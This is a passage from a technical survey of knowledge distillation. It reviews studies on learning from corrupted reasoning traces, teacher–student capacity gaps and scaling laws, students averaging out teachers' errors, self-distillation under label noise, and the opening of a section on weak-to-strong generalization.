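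To investigate, Li and colleagues damaged 4,618 correct traces from QwQ in various ways and trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on each version. The scores are averages over four mathematics tests.

| Training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (the student before training) | 56.7% |
| Intact, correct traces | 66.3% |
| Traces that reach a wrong answer | 63.1% |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0% |
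| All digits replaced at random | 2.7% |
| All words such as "wait" removed | 63.0% |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| All steps replaced by steps from other problems | 44.5% |

A student could learn from traces full of false arithmetic but gained nothing from true steps in a random order. Li and colleagues somewhat overstate their results when they conclude that the structure of a trace matters and the content of each step hardly does. The student gained 9.6 points from intact traces. Wrong answers reduced that gain by 3.2 points, or a third, and random digits reduced it by nearly half. The smaller differences are also unreliable, since removing 20% of the reasoning words did more harm than removing 50%.

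A trace that ends in a wrong answer may be right in almost every step, so it's a weaker test than the random digits. But Yu and colleagues ran it on a larger scale. Qwen3-4B answered 3,000 problems 16 times each, which gave 22,222 correct traces and 25,778 wrong ones. Students trained only on wrong traces kept 94.7% of the gain in mathematics. (Wrong traces come more often from hard problems, which may have helped them.)

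Yu and colleagues then tested students on the problems they had trained on. Qwen3-4B-Base had solved about 13% of them before training. After training only on traces with wrong answers, it solved 34.6%, compared with 36.4% for the student trained on correct traces. A student that copied the wrong traces exactly would have scored zero, so these students were not the faithful imitators that the ceiling argument assumes.

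Yu and colleagues' best evidence that distillation elicits ability the student already has comes from easy problems. They selected 444 problems that Qwen3-8B-Base already solved in at least seven of eight attempts, and trained it on many traces for those problems alone. It improved on the mathematics tests about as much as it did after training on 3,000 random problems. Because it could already solve the 444 problems, learning new answers can't explain much of that gain. Yu and colleagues also found that 500 problems with 128 sampled traces each worked as well as 16,000 problems with four each. This seems to conflict with *s1*, where 1,000 examples chosen at random did much worse than 1,000 chosen for quality, difficulty and variety. The results probably differ because Yu and colleagues had tens of thousands of traces, so poor ones mattered less.

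Another hint comes from Li and colleagues, who let the untrained student try each OlympiadBench problem several times and used the known answer to pick out a correct attempt. With 2 to 16 attempts per problem, it did about as well as the trained student did with one. Models that gained little from repeated attempts, such as Llama-3.1-8B, also gained little from training on the traces.

There is also good evidence that traces teach the student new abilities. If they only elicited abilities the base model already had, the base model should catch up when given enough attempts. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compared DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student with its base model and found that the student stayed clearly ahead at every number of attempts. The student trained on 920 examples got 61.2% of single attempts right on AIME 2024, while its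 base model solved 46.9% of the problems when given eight attempts at each.

DeepSeek's own comparison supports the same conclusion. The company trained Qwen2.5-32B-Base with reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps, without a teacher's traces, and the model scored 47.0% on AIME 2024. The student trained on R1's traces scored 72.6%, so the traces contributed something that the long reinforcement learning run had not.

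*Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) suggests how both readings can be right. It compares a student of R1 with a "reasoning-only" student, whose training passed on reasoning patterns without new knowledge. R1's student improved even on questions that its base model had never or almost never solved. The reasoning-only student improved on average but could no longer solve 7 of the 18 hard questions that the base model had solved occasionally, compared with 2 for R1's student. The samples are small, but the results are consistent with the view that a modest set of traces draws out abilities the base model already has, while a large set with much new material also teaches new ones.

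A student can also learn a way of working without learning any new facts. In the experiments of Li and colleagues, the average answer on AIME 2024 grew from 825 tokens to 15,902 after training, about 19 times as long. The trained student tries an approach, checks it and backtracks when it fails, using mathematics it already knew. Yu and colleagues favour this account, and it seems to fit the small datasets best. If so, much of the gain depends on extra inference compute. A base model given the same number of attempts as the student still gets far fewer tokens, so the comparisons that favour teaching are somewhat unfair to the base model.

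### Telling style from skill

The most useful comparison is with the student's own base model. Gudibande and colleagues would have reached the opposite conclusion if they had compared their students only with ChatGPT, using only human raters. For a fair comparison, the base model should get a few worked examples that show the answer format, and as many total tokens as the student. Otherwise a student that has only learned to finish its answers in the right format will appear to have learned the subject.

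Held-out tests need to differ in kind from the training data. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* also reports that its student rose from 8.3% to 50.0% on AIME 2025. The gain was nearly the same as on the 2024 problems, so leaked answers to the older test probably don't explain the improvement. But AIME 2025 is still competition mathematics. The multilingual problems and the formal constraints were harder for R1's students because the students had trained on nothing similar.

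For factual claims, the grader has to know the answer or look it up, because fluency misled the crowd workers. Reasoning needs to be checked too. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) trained models on grade-school problems whose working a program can check line by line. On the hardest problems, 31.6% of the correct answers came with invalid working, even though the training traces were all valid. More than half of those invalid traces had correct arithmetic and form, and failed only because they misused the quantities in the problem. A model trained on traces swapped between unrelated problems still got 82% of familiar problems right but never produced a valid trace. To a developer, such a model's working would look like reasoning and the final answer would usually be correct, but the steps would not support it.

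## How teacher strength and student size limit what transfers

A small student may learn less from a very strong teacher than from a middling one, a problem known as the capacity gap. A student can therefore perform far worse than its teacher even when the developer has plenty of data and access to the teacher's full output probabilities.

### The capacity gap

Busbridge and colleagues measured the gap in language models by improving the teacher while keeping the student and its training data fixed. The student's loss on real text fell at first, then levelled off and eventually rose. The KL divergence between teacher and student grew as the teacher improved, so better teachers were harder to copy.

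They also proved that a gap can arise in a simple mathematical model. The target is a sum of components, and the student can represent fewer of them than a large teacher. Each model's overall size, the square root of the sum of its squared components, is also limited. Suppose the target has 16 components of size 1, the student can represent only the first four, and the size limit is 2 for every model. A small teacher that can represent the same four components learns them exactly. A large teacher can represent all 16, but it has to shrink each one to 0.5 to stay within the limit.

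| | Small teacher | Large teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Components it can represent | 4 | 16 |
| Size it gives to each | 1 | 0.5 |
| Teacher's squared error | 12 | 4 |
| Squared error of its student | 12 | 13 |

The student perfectly copies the four components it can represent, whichever teacher it learns from. It does worse with the large teacher because that teacher shrank those four to make room for twelve that the student can't represent. In this model, the gap comes from this tradeoff and would vanish if the teacher had no size limit. It's unclear whether strong language models make any such tradeoff, since they usually predict easy text at least as well as weaker models do.

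Busbridge and colleagues found the same pattern in small neural networks trained on a puzzle. The input marks one position in a row of eight digits. If the digit there is 0, the answer is that position. Otherwise, the network has to find the other position with the same digit, which is harder. A mid-sized student did best with a mid-sized teacher. The student also did worse when the teacher stayed the same size but trained on too much data, so a gap doesn't require a difference in size.

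Busbridge and colleagues cite two remedies from earlier research. One is to have the large model teach a medium-sized one, which then teaches the small student, so neither has to copy a model far beyond its own capacity. The other is to stop the large teacher's training early. Both may work simply because they give the student a weaker teacher. An intermediate teacher also requires an extra training run and adds a generation in which errors can build up.

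### A scaling law for distillation

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a model's loss from its size and training data. Busbridge and colleagues fitted one for distilled students:

L_S = L_T + G × (A/N^a + B/D^b)^g

G = L_T^(−c₀) × [1 + (L_T / (d₁ × L₀))^(1/f₁)]^(−c₁ × f₁)

L_S and L_T are the student's and teacher's losses on real text. The student has N parameters and trains on D tokens. L₀ is the loss the student would reach by ordinary training on the same number of tokens. The other letters are positive fitted constants.

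The student's loss is the teacher's loss plus a shortfall. The shortfall shrinks as the student gets more parameters or more data. It grows as the teacher improves, because G rises when L_T falls. A better teacher therefore lowers the first term and raises the second, and the student gets worse once the increase exceeds the decrease. The expression in square brackets changes how steeply the shortfall grows when the ratio of L_T to L₀ reaches d₁, which is roughly where the teacher becomes a stronger learner than the student.

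Busbridge and colleagues found that the teacher's size and training data affect the student's loss only through the teacher's own loss, so neither appears in their formula.

The formula assumes the imitation ceiling, because the shortfall goes to zero with unlimited parameters and data but can never be negative. Yet some students in the experiments reached a lower loss than their teachers. These students trained only on the teacher's probabilities, so learning from the true next tokens can't explain their lower loss. Busbridge and colleagues treat them as cases of a strong student learning from a weak teacher. The formula predicts the measured losses to within about 1%, so it can come close in these cases, but it can't predict a student loss below the teacher's.

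The law also helps a developer divide a fixed amount of computation among training the student, running the teacher to get its probabilities, and training a teacher if none exists yet. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and training takes about six. Suppose a teacher with 7 billion parameters trains on 140 billion tokens and then teaches a student with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens. Training the student takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations, running the teacher takes 2.8 × 10²⁰, and training the teacher takes 5.9 × 10²¹, about 49 times as much as training the student.

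| Student's parameters | Total operations | Best split according to the law |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 3 billion | Up to 10²¹ | Mostly training the teacher |
| Up to 3 billion | 10²⁵ or more | Equal amounts on training the student and running the teacher, much less on training the teacher |
| 10 billion or more | Up to 10²¹ | Mostly training the student |
| 10 billion or more | 10²⁵ or more | Equal amounts on all three |

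The best teacher size grows with the compute budget until the teacher is slightly larger than the student. Running an even larger teacher over all the student's data would take too much compute, so it is better to train the teacher for longer. The rows for 10²⁵ operations are extrapolations, since training the largest model in the experiments on the largest dataset would have taken only about 4 × 10²² operations.

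### When distillation beats ordinary training

If the budget includes training the teacher, the law predicts that ordinary training always gives a better student than distillation. A developer who wants a single model and has no teacher would therefore do better to train it directly. Distillation can be worthwhile if a teacher already exists, or if the developer will also use the teacher for other students or as a product.

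Even when the teacher's computation isn't counted, distillation beats ordinary training only up to a certain amount of data or computation, which is higher for larger students. Beyond that amount, ordinary training matches distillation if the teacher's loss is optimal for the student, and outperforms it otherwise. A teacher only approximates real text, so the approximation stops being useful once the student has enough real text to learn from.

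Earlier research on image classifiers found that distillation works best when training is very long. Busbridge and colleagues aren't certain why their results differ, but they point out that the image classifiers saw a small set of pictures many times, while their models rarely saw the same text twice. They also trained students on English web text using the teacher's full probabilities, so the law may not apply to students trained on a teacher's written answers.

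### A weak teacher can help, and a strong one can help less

Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, studied students that learn from a teacher and from real text at once. They trained 24 teachers, in four sizes and on six amounts of text, and used each to teach a 1.7-billion-parameter student on 50 billion tokens. For each teacher, they tried six values of α (the weight on the teacher's probabilities) from 0.2 to 1 and reported the best result. The table shows the student's gain on 15 multiple-choice tests over the same student trained without a teacher.

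| Teacher's training tokens | 0.7B teacher | 1.7B teacher | 3.8B teacher | 8B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | −0.5% | −0.4% | −0.8% | +0.9% |
| 30 billion | +1.3% | +1.4% | +2.6% | +4.3% |
| 50 billion | +0.7% | +1.5% | +3.4% | +3.2% |
| 80 billion | +0.9% | +1.8% | +3.6% | +3.9% |
| 100 billion | +0.7% | +1.9% | +3.3% | +3.2% |
| 300 billion | +1.5% | +4.3% | +3.5% | +2.8% |

These are relative gains averaged over the tests, so the gains in percentage points are smaller. For example, the student scored 40.1% without a teacher and 40.3% with the 0.7B teacher trained on 30 billion tokens, which the table lists as a gain of 1.3%.

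Lu and Liu conclude that a teacher smaller and less trained than its student can still help, but the evidence from that teacher is weak. On five of the 15 tests, the student without a teacher scored within 1.5 points of random guessing, so changes there are mostly noise. On the other ten, the average gain was only 0.2%. The teacher also slightly worsened the student's perplexity (e raised to the power of the average loss; lower is better).

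The evidence is better for the teacher with the same size and training budget as the student. It improved the student's results on those ten tests by only 0.1%, but it improved perplexity by 1.0% on text from the training source and by 3.5% on other text. The 0.7B teachers trained on at least 80 billion tokens also improved perplexity on both kinds of text.

The second conclusion is that a stronger teacher can help less. At 300 billion tokens, the 1.7B teacher raised accuracy by 4.3% and the 8B teacher by 2.8%. This gap depends on how α is chosen. When Lu and Liu picked one α per teacher across all evaluations, the gains were 3.2% and 2.8%. With α at 1, they were 3.6% and 1.2%. On text from the training source, however, the 8B teacher helped more, improving perplexity by 4.0% compared with 3.3%.

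These results support only part of the scaling law. On text from the training source, with a high α, the teacher's loss predicted the student's improvement regardless of the teacher's size, consistent with the law. On other text and on the multiple-choice tests, the teacher's loss predicted improvement poorly. A developer who chose a teacher by its loss alone could easily choose the wrong one for the tasks that matter.

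### Which students beat their teachers

The gains above are over the student's own baseline. The table below compares accuracy with the teacher's instead, averaged over the same 15 tests.

| Teacher | Teacher's accuracy | Student without a teacher | Distilled student |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7B, 30 billion tokens | 37.8% | 40.1% | 40.3% |
| 0.7B, 300 billion tokens | 40.1% | 40.1% | 40.4% |
| 1.7B, 50 billion tokens | 39.9% | 40.1% | 40.6% |
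| 1.7B, 300 billion tokens | 43.2% | 40.1% | 41.7% |
| 8B, 300 billion tokens | 46.6% | 40.1% | 41.0% |

Of the 24 distilled students, 11 beat their teachers, and the same 11 had lower perplexity than their teachers on text from the training source. But none of those 11 teachers was clearly better than the student would have been without a teacher. Distillation improved many of the students, but the teachers that were clearly better than their students would have been alone still outperformed them after distillation, including the teacher that produced the largest gain.

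When α was 1, the students learned nothing from the true next tokens, and weak teachers worsened their performance. The weakest teacher had a perplexity of 21.2. Its student would have reached 12.2 by ordinary training but reached only about 20.5 by imitation. The 0.7B teacher trained on 30 billion tokens had a perplexity of 16.3, and its student reached about 16.0. Only four of the 24 pure imitators had lower perplexity than their teachers, by about 3% at most. Pure imitation therefore limited students to roughly their teachers' performance at best, even when a student had more than twice as many parameters as its teacher.

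These losses also qualify the earlier finding by Busbridge and colleagues that dropping the true-data term made little difference. In Lu and Liu's experiments, dropping it made little difference with the strongest teachers but mattered a lot with the weak ones.

### Choosing a teacher for on-policy distillation

In on-policy distillation, the teacher has to give useful guidance on text that the student wrote. In *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation*, Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues (2026) measured, without training any students, how useful this guidance would be. They sampled many continuations of a student's partial answers to find which next tokens tended to lead to a correct result. From this they computed the change to the student's probabilities that would raise its success rate fastest, and compared it with the change that distillation would make. A score of 1 means the two changes point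 in the same direction, 0 that they are unrelated, and −1 that they are opposed.

The experiments tested two students, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B, on BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) and MMLU. Some teachers were larger models, and others were copies of the student with a worked solution added to the prompt.

| Teacher | 0.6B, BoolQ | 0.6B, MMLU | 1.7B, BoolQ | 1.7B, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
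| Student with a correct solution | 0.047 | 0.040 | 0.028 | 0.010 |
| Student with a summary of a correct solution | 0.041 | 0.047 | 0.050 | 0.036 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.018 | 0.000 | 0.040 | 0.017 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.018 | 0.011 | 0.053 | 0.014 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.016 | 0.015 | 0.036 | 0.017 |

The smaller student got better guidance from itself than from any larger model. For the larger student, Qwen3-8B gave the best guidance on BoolQ but not on MMLU. Armandpour and colleagues suggest that guidance helps only if the student can understand it, and that a 0.6B model can't follow the reasoning of a much larger one.

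The data fit this idea but don't establish it. The margins of error are between 0.02 and 0.04, so many of the rankings could change. The self-teachers had also seen a correct solution, while the larger models had not, which may explain much of their lead. If the capacity gap explained the results, the 14B teacher should have been clearly worse than the 4B teacher for the smallest student, but it wasn't.

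Armandpour and colleagues give a firmer, mathematical reason why the student limits what transfers. With the usual on-policy loss, the push on each token is proportional to the probability the student already gives it. Suppose there are two possible next tokens, and the student gives the right one a probability of 0.001 while the teacher gives it 0.5. The push towards the right token is about 0.007. With ordinary soft labels, the push is the difference between the two probabilities, 0.499, which is about 70 times as strong. On-policy distillation is therefore good at strengthening responses to which the student already gives some probability, but slow to teach it very unlikely ones.

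### What causes the gap

Lu and Liu attribute the weaker results of strong teachers to poor compatibility but don't explain what causes it. They did measure how distillation changed perplexity at individual tokens. Perplexity improved by 30% to 40% where the true next token was among the teacher's ten most probable tokens but not among the undistilled student's. In the opposite case, it got 55% to 65% worse. These results explain why a weak teacher needs a low α, but not why a very strong teacher would help less, because all the teachers in this analysis had trained on only 50 billion tokens, too few for the decline to appear clearly.

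The best-supported explanation is that a strong teacher learns things the student can't. Busbridge and colleagues proved that this can cause a gap in their mathematical model and found the same pattern in controlled experiments on small networks. For language models, they showed only that students copy the teacher less accurately as the teacher improves. This fits the explanation, but it would also happen if the student needed more training to match a better teacher.

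## How a student averages out its teacher's random mistakes

A student that trains on many of its teacher's answers can average out the random mistakes, because they vary from one answer to the next. Averaging preserves systematic mistakes, which recur every time.

### Random and systematic mistakes

Suppose a teacher chooses among ten possible answers to each question. It gives the right one 40% of the time and each of the nine wrong ones about 6.7% of the time. A student trained on enough of these answers learns the same probabilities. If the student always gives its most probable answer, it is right every time, because the right answer is six times as likely as any other.

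Now suppose the teacher's most probable answer is wrong on 20% of the questions. On these questions, it gives one particular wrong answer 40% of the time and the right answer only 6.7% of the time. A student that always gives its own most probable answer gets all of these questions wrong, so it cannot score above 80%.

| How the model answers | Random mistakes only | Wrong favourite on 20% of questions |
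|---|---|---|
| One sample at temperature 1 | 40% | 33% |
| Most probable answer | 100% | 80% |

Each row applies equally to the teacher and the student, so with a single teacher of this kind, averaging alone doesn't put the student ahead in a fair comparison. (Training on majority votes over the teacher's samples does the same averaging before the student sees the data.)

### Several teachers with different mistakes

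Zhang and colleagues prove that a perfect copy sampled at temperature 1 can't beat its best expert. They also prove three results about low temperatures. The general condition, Proposition 2, is that a student beats every expert at all sufficiently low temperatures if and only if it beats them when it always gives its most probable answer.

Proposition 3 covers a single expert that answers at random some of the time and perfectly otherwise. The teacher with only random mistakes fits this description if it guesses two thirds of the time, since its accuracy is then 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/10 = 40%. The proposition compares a student at low temperature with an expert that still guesses, so it doesn't change the conclusion about a fair comparison.

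Proposition 4 is more interesting. It covers several experts, each of whom is perfect in one subject and guesses in all the others. Suppose there are three experts, three equally common subjects and ten possible answers. On any question, one expert gives the right answer for certain and the other two hit it a tenth of the time, so its average probability is

(1 + 0.1 + 0.1) / 3 = 0.4

Each wrong answer gets a probability of (0 + 0.1 + 0.1) / 3, or about 0.067. The student therefore learns the same probabilities as before, and its most probable answer is always right. But a low temperature no longer helps the teachers, because an expert gives all ten answers equal probability outside its own subject. Each expert scores 40% overall at any temperature. The student surpasses all three in a fair comparison, although a developer who could run all three experts and average their probabilities would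 do equally well.

### The chess experiments

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea with games played by human chess players. They trained models with 50 million parameters on games from the website Lichess, using only games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 or 1500. The models received each game as text, with the moves and the result but no ratings, picture of the board or rules. Each model then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish, set to levels rated between about 1550 and 2140. A model lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

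The models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500 at a temperature of 0.001, although the paper elsewhere puts the 1000 model nearer 1450. Both surpassed the players they learned from only at low temperatures. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 didn't surpass them at any temperature.

To see where the gain came from, Zhang and colleagues analysed 100 games played by the 1000 model and used Stockfish to estimate its chance of winning after each possible move. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised this chance from 37.8% to 40.0% on average, and the model chose the move Stockfish rated best 29.6% of the time, up from 22.6%. The chance of winning rose sharply in a few positions and changed little in most, as one would expect if weak players mostly play sensible moves but occasionally make blunders that differ from player to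 player.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the third model failed because its data were less diverse. A player rated 1000 may resemble a player rated 1500 who makes extra random errors, but the same may not be true of players rated 1500 and 2000. Stronger players would then share more of their weaknesses, which a vote can't remove. In positions that occurred more than 100 times, the players' moves did vary most in the dataset capped at 1000 and least in the one capped at 1500.

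This explanation is plausible but rests on only three models. The measure of diversity also leaves out most of the middle game, where positions rarely repeat. The two successful models both ended up near 1500, which may be about as well as a network of this size can play from text alone. Training a larger model on the same three datasets would help distinguish between the two explanations.

### Three ways to outdo a group

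Voting is only one way for a student to outdo a group of teachers. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls it skill denoising and distinguishes it from two other ways, skill selection and skill generalisation.

Abreu and colleagues tested denoising with invented facts about fictional people and places, so that the student couldn't have seen them in pretraining. Each of 100 simulated experts had a 20% chance of holding the right version of each fact, and otherwise held a plausible wrong one. A small language model trained on 10 million paragraphs by these experts completed more than 80% of the facts correctly at temperature zero, compared with about 20% at temperature 1. Each expert repeats the same false belief whenever the fact comes up, so no temperature setting would help an individual expert, but the false beliefs vary randomly across the group. However,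 the experts' errors were independent by design, and the researchers acknowledge that real non-experts often share misconceptions.

Skill selection works when people write more about what they understand, as in the earlier case of two experts who answer only the questions they know. It doesn't need their errors to be independent. With two experts, it can work only if each tends to supply more of the data on the questions it answers better than the other. In the experiments, each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts, concentrated in certain areas. The student still became highly accurate when there were enough experts and they mostly kept to their own areas.

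Skill generalisation covers questions that no expert can answer. One source might give the town where a composer was born, and another the country that the town is in. A student could combine the two and name the country where the composer was born, even if neither source did. Averaging can't produce such an answer. Zhang and colleagues make a similar point about their chess models, whose results show that the models removed errors, not that they could find solutions beyond human experts.

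### Smoothing across similar inputs

A literal vote requires several answers to the same question. Most chess positions after about the fifteenth move occur only once in the data, so the models probably combined evidence from similar positions. A student can correct a single teacher's mistakes in the same way.

Suppose a training set contains 100 similar photographs of dogs, and someone has labelled ten of them "cat". A network that memorises its training labels calls those ten dogs cats at any temperature. A smoother model has to treat similar photographs alike, so it calls all 100 dogs, following the majority of the labels. Changing the temperature doesn't correct the errors because each photograph's label is fixed, but averaging across photographs does because the errors are scattered among them at random. A student that averages in this way can outperform its teacher even when both run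 at low temperature.

Researchers have mainly studied the effect in self-distillation, where the student has the same architecture and size as its teacher and often trains on the same inputs. A single student's gains therefore can't come from extra capacity, and often can't come from new examples. In *Born Again Neural Networks* (2018), Furlanello, Lipton and colleagues reported gains on image and language tasks, some of them from ensembles of successive students.

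### The linear-regression case

The simplest model of self-distillation has one input x and one output y, with y = θx + noise. The teacher has to estimate the number θ from noisy examples. Let S be the sum of x² over the examples. Ordinary least squares estimates θ as Σxy / S, which equals θ + e, where e is the error caused by the noise. Developers often add regularisation, a penalty on large parameters that discourages a model from fitting noise. With a penalty of strength λ on the square of the estimate, the teacher's estimate becomes

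teacher = Σxy / (S + λ) = s × (θ + e), where s = S / (S + λ)

The student trains on the same inputs with the same penalty, but its labels are the teacher's predictions, teacher × x, instead of y:

student = Σ(x × teacher × x) / (S + λ) = s × teacher = s² × (θ + e)

Since s is less than 1, the student's estimate is the teacher's, shrunk once more. Every further generation multiplies it by s again. Shrinking reduces the noise, but it reduces the true signal too. If k is the total shrinkage and v is the variance of e, the expected squared error is

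(1 − k)² × θ² + k² × v

The table shows this error for θ = 1 and s = 0.8.

| Model | Shrinkage k | Error with heavy noise (v = 1) | Error with light noise (v = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| First student | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.17 |
| Second student | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| Third student | 0.41 | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| Seventh student | 0.17 | 0.72 | 0.70 |

With heavy noise, the first two rounds of distillation help, the third hurts slightly, and the seventh student is worse than the original teacher. With light noise, even the first round hurts. Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett proved a much more general version of this result in *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space* (2020). Each round strengthens the regularisation, so a few rounds can reduce overfitting, but more rounds eventually leave the model too simple to fit the data.

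In this one-input case, a better choice of penalty would give the teacher any advantage the student has. Setting λ equal to S gives k = 0.5, the best possible value with heavy noise, without any distillation.

With many inputs, the student can have a real advantage. *Understanding Self-Distillation in the Presence of Label Noise* (Das and Sanghavi, 2023) analyses this case. Each direction in the data has its own shrinkage factor, which is close to 1 where the data vary a lot and smaller where they vary little. Distillation squares every factor, so 0.9 and 0.5 become 0.81 and 0.25. A heavier penalty that lowered the 0.9 to 0.81 would lower the 0.5 only to 0.32. The student therefore suppresses the weak directions more than a heavier penalty would, which helps if they contain mostly noise.

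Das and Sanghavi prove that self-distillation can beat training with the best possible penalty when enough of the signal lies in the directions where the data vary most. They prove that in some other cases it gives no improvement over the best penalty, however noisy the labels are.

### Experiments with wrong labels

Das and Sanghavi then tested self-distillation on photographs, training only the last layer of an already trained network. They replaced some of the training labels with random wrong ones. The table shows the student's test accuracy minus the teacher's, in percentage points, when the student trained only on the teacher's soft labels.

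| Share of wrong labels | Caltech-256 | CIFAR-100 | Food-101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −0.04 | −0.23 | −0.37 |
| 10% | +2.51 | +0.63 | +0.10 |
| 30% | +6.14 | +1.34 | +0.47 |
| 50% | +8.54 | +2.11 | +1.12 |

As in the regression example, distillation was slightly harmful without noise and helped more as the noise increased. These comparisons used the same fixed penalty for both models, so a heavier penalty might have given the teacher part of the same gain.

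Das and Sanghavi also found in their analysis that when labels are very noisy, the best value of α, the weight on the teacher's outputs, can exceed 1. The weight on the given labels is then negative, which pushes the student away from them. On Caltech-256 with half the labels wrong, raising α from 1 to 1.5 increased the student's lead from 8.5 to 10.0 points. With a different pretrained network, raising it from 1 to 3.5 increased the lead from 2.0 to 5.9 points.

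Das and Sanghavi prove that in classification with two classes, a student can correct all of its teacher's mistakes. At one setting of the penalty, if 40% of the labels are wrong, the teacher is right on 60% of examples and the student on all of them. The teacher gets the mislabelled examples wrong, but its predictions are less confident than the labels because similar examples with correct labels pull them toward the right class. When the student trains on these softened labels, the same effect moves its predictions past 50% to the right class. If few enough labels are wrong, the teacher is already perfect, and if too many are wrong, the student fails too.

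The proof assumes that all examples within a class are equally similar. It also treats accuracy on the training examples as accuracy in general, so the teacher's 40% error rate comes from wrong labels it has memorised. The student's lead on new examples could be much smaller.

*The Effect of Optimal Self-Distillation in Noisy Gaussian Mixture Model* (Takanami, Takahashi and Sakata, 2025) makes the comparison fairer by choosing the best penalty for the teacher as well as for the student. The data form two overlapping clouds of points, some with the wrong label, and a linear classifier has to separate the clouds. The paper's formulas come from the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that isn't fully rigorous, but simulations matched them.

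When all the labels were correct, one round of distillation lowered the error rate by less than 0.4 points. When some labels were wrong, the gains were larger, and the teacher's hard pseudo-labels usually worked nearly as well as its soft ones. Takanami and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes mainly from correcting labels rather than from the extra information in the teacher's probabilities.

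Distillation helped most on medium-sized datasets. A teacher trained on little data is too inaccurate to correct many labels, while one trained on plenty is already so accurate that the student has little to gain. In a test on cat and dog photographs with 40% of the labels flipped, distillation lowered the error rate by about 5% at intermediate dataset sizes and hardly at all at large ones.

Repeated rounds could again do harm, eventually leaving the classifier no better than random guessing when every round used a very heavy penalty and there was too little data for the amount of scatter in the clouds. Stopping after a few rounds avoided this. When the classes were unequal in size, the classifier could also drift towards putting nearly everything in one class. Takanami and colleagues largely fixed this by keeping the classifier's offset (the constant that sets how readily it chooses each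 class) at its value from before distillation.

Wrong labels can't explain every gain. Stanton and colleagues' self-distilled student beat its teacher on ordinary photographs whose labels hadn't been deliberately corrupted. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li offer another explanation in *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning* (2020). A network might learn to recognise some cars by their wheels and others by their headlights, and the features it learns depend partly on its random starting weights. An ensemble combines the features of its members. A self-distilled student can similarly combine features it learns because of its own starting weights with others it learns from the teacher's outputs.

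This may also explain why Das and Sanghavi saw no gain on clean labels. They trained only the last layer, and that training reaches the same solution from any starting point, so the student had no features that the teacher lacked.

### Inherited mistakes

Students also copy mistakes they would not otherwise have made. Agarwal, Khare and Kumar (2026) measured this on simulated particle physics data in *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* A jet is a spray of particles from a collision, and the task is to pick out the jets that come from top quarks. The study trained five small students with each of six teachers, using both the teachers' soft labels and the true labels.

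The table shows results for one student, a small transformer, with the weakest of the six teachers (ParT) and the strongest (the pretrained ParT). Each number is how many background jets (those not from top quarks) a model wrongly accepted when its threshold was set to accept half of the real top jets. In each pair, the first number is for the student trained without a teacher and the second is for the distilled student.

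| Teacher | Errors on jets the teacher got right | Errors on jets the teacher got wrong | Student's total errors | Teacher's total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParT | 185 → 87 | 329 → 372 | 514 → 459 | about 510 |
| Pretrained ParT | 303 → 100 | 211 → 235 | 514 → 335 | about 310 |

Distillation from ParT made the student repeat 43 more of ParT's errors but make 98 fewer errors that ParT didn't make. The student still avoided about 140 of ParT's errors and made only 87 that ParT didn't, so it had fewer errors overall. Distillation from the pretrained ParT improved the student much more, but that teacher remained slightly better than its student.

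All five students of ParT beat it on the study's main accuracy measure. But two of them had already beaten it without a teacher, and the true labels probably helped all five, so the result doesn't show that averaging alone made them more accurate than ParT.

Students inherited errors specific to their own teacher. When two teachers disagreed about a background jet, a student was more likely to accept it as a top jet if its own teacher did. Distillation did the most harm on the tenth of top jets that the pretrained ParT teacher rated least likely to be top jets. The teacher misclassified about half of these as background. Students trained without distillation did better than the teacher on these jets, but distillation pulled them towards its errors.

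Agarwal and colleagues also averaged the outputs of three training runs of the same teacher, which can remove errors specific to one run. This improved every teacher on the main accuracy measure, but it helped the two pretrained teachers less because their runs started from the same pretrained weights and differed less. They trained five students on the averaged outputs of one of the other teachers, and all five did better than they had with a single run of that teacher.

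## Stronger students trained by weaker teachers

A student can surpass a weaker teacher if it already has most of the relevant knowledge from pretraining. The teacher's labels then mainly show the student what the task is, and the student can draw on its own knowledge where the labels are wrong. This contradicts the first premise of the ceiling argument, that everything the student learns about the task comes from the teacher. Lu and Liu's pure imitators trained from scratch, so they had no such knowledge, and few beat even a weak teacher.

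### The 2023 experiments

Research on this kind of training in language models began with *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023). The OpenAI team wanted to know whether people could train models more capable than themselves, so they used a small model in place of the human supervisor and a large one in place of the more capable model. All were base models from the GPT-4 family, and the largest had used about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest.

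Each experiment had three steps. The researchers fine-tuned a small model on true labels and had it label new examples. They fine-tuned a large model on those labels. Finally, they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the large model on true labels, to estimate the best score it could reach. They then computed the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

The ceiling is the score of the copy trained on true labels. A PGR of 0 means the student did no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means the teacher's labels worked as well as true ones. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) notes that later studies adopted the same three steps.

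In a side experiment on photographs, the teacher was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. The students were simple classifiers built on top of two networks that had learned from unlabelled images.

| Student's network | Teacher | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 58% |
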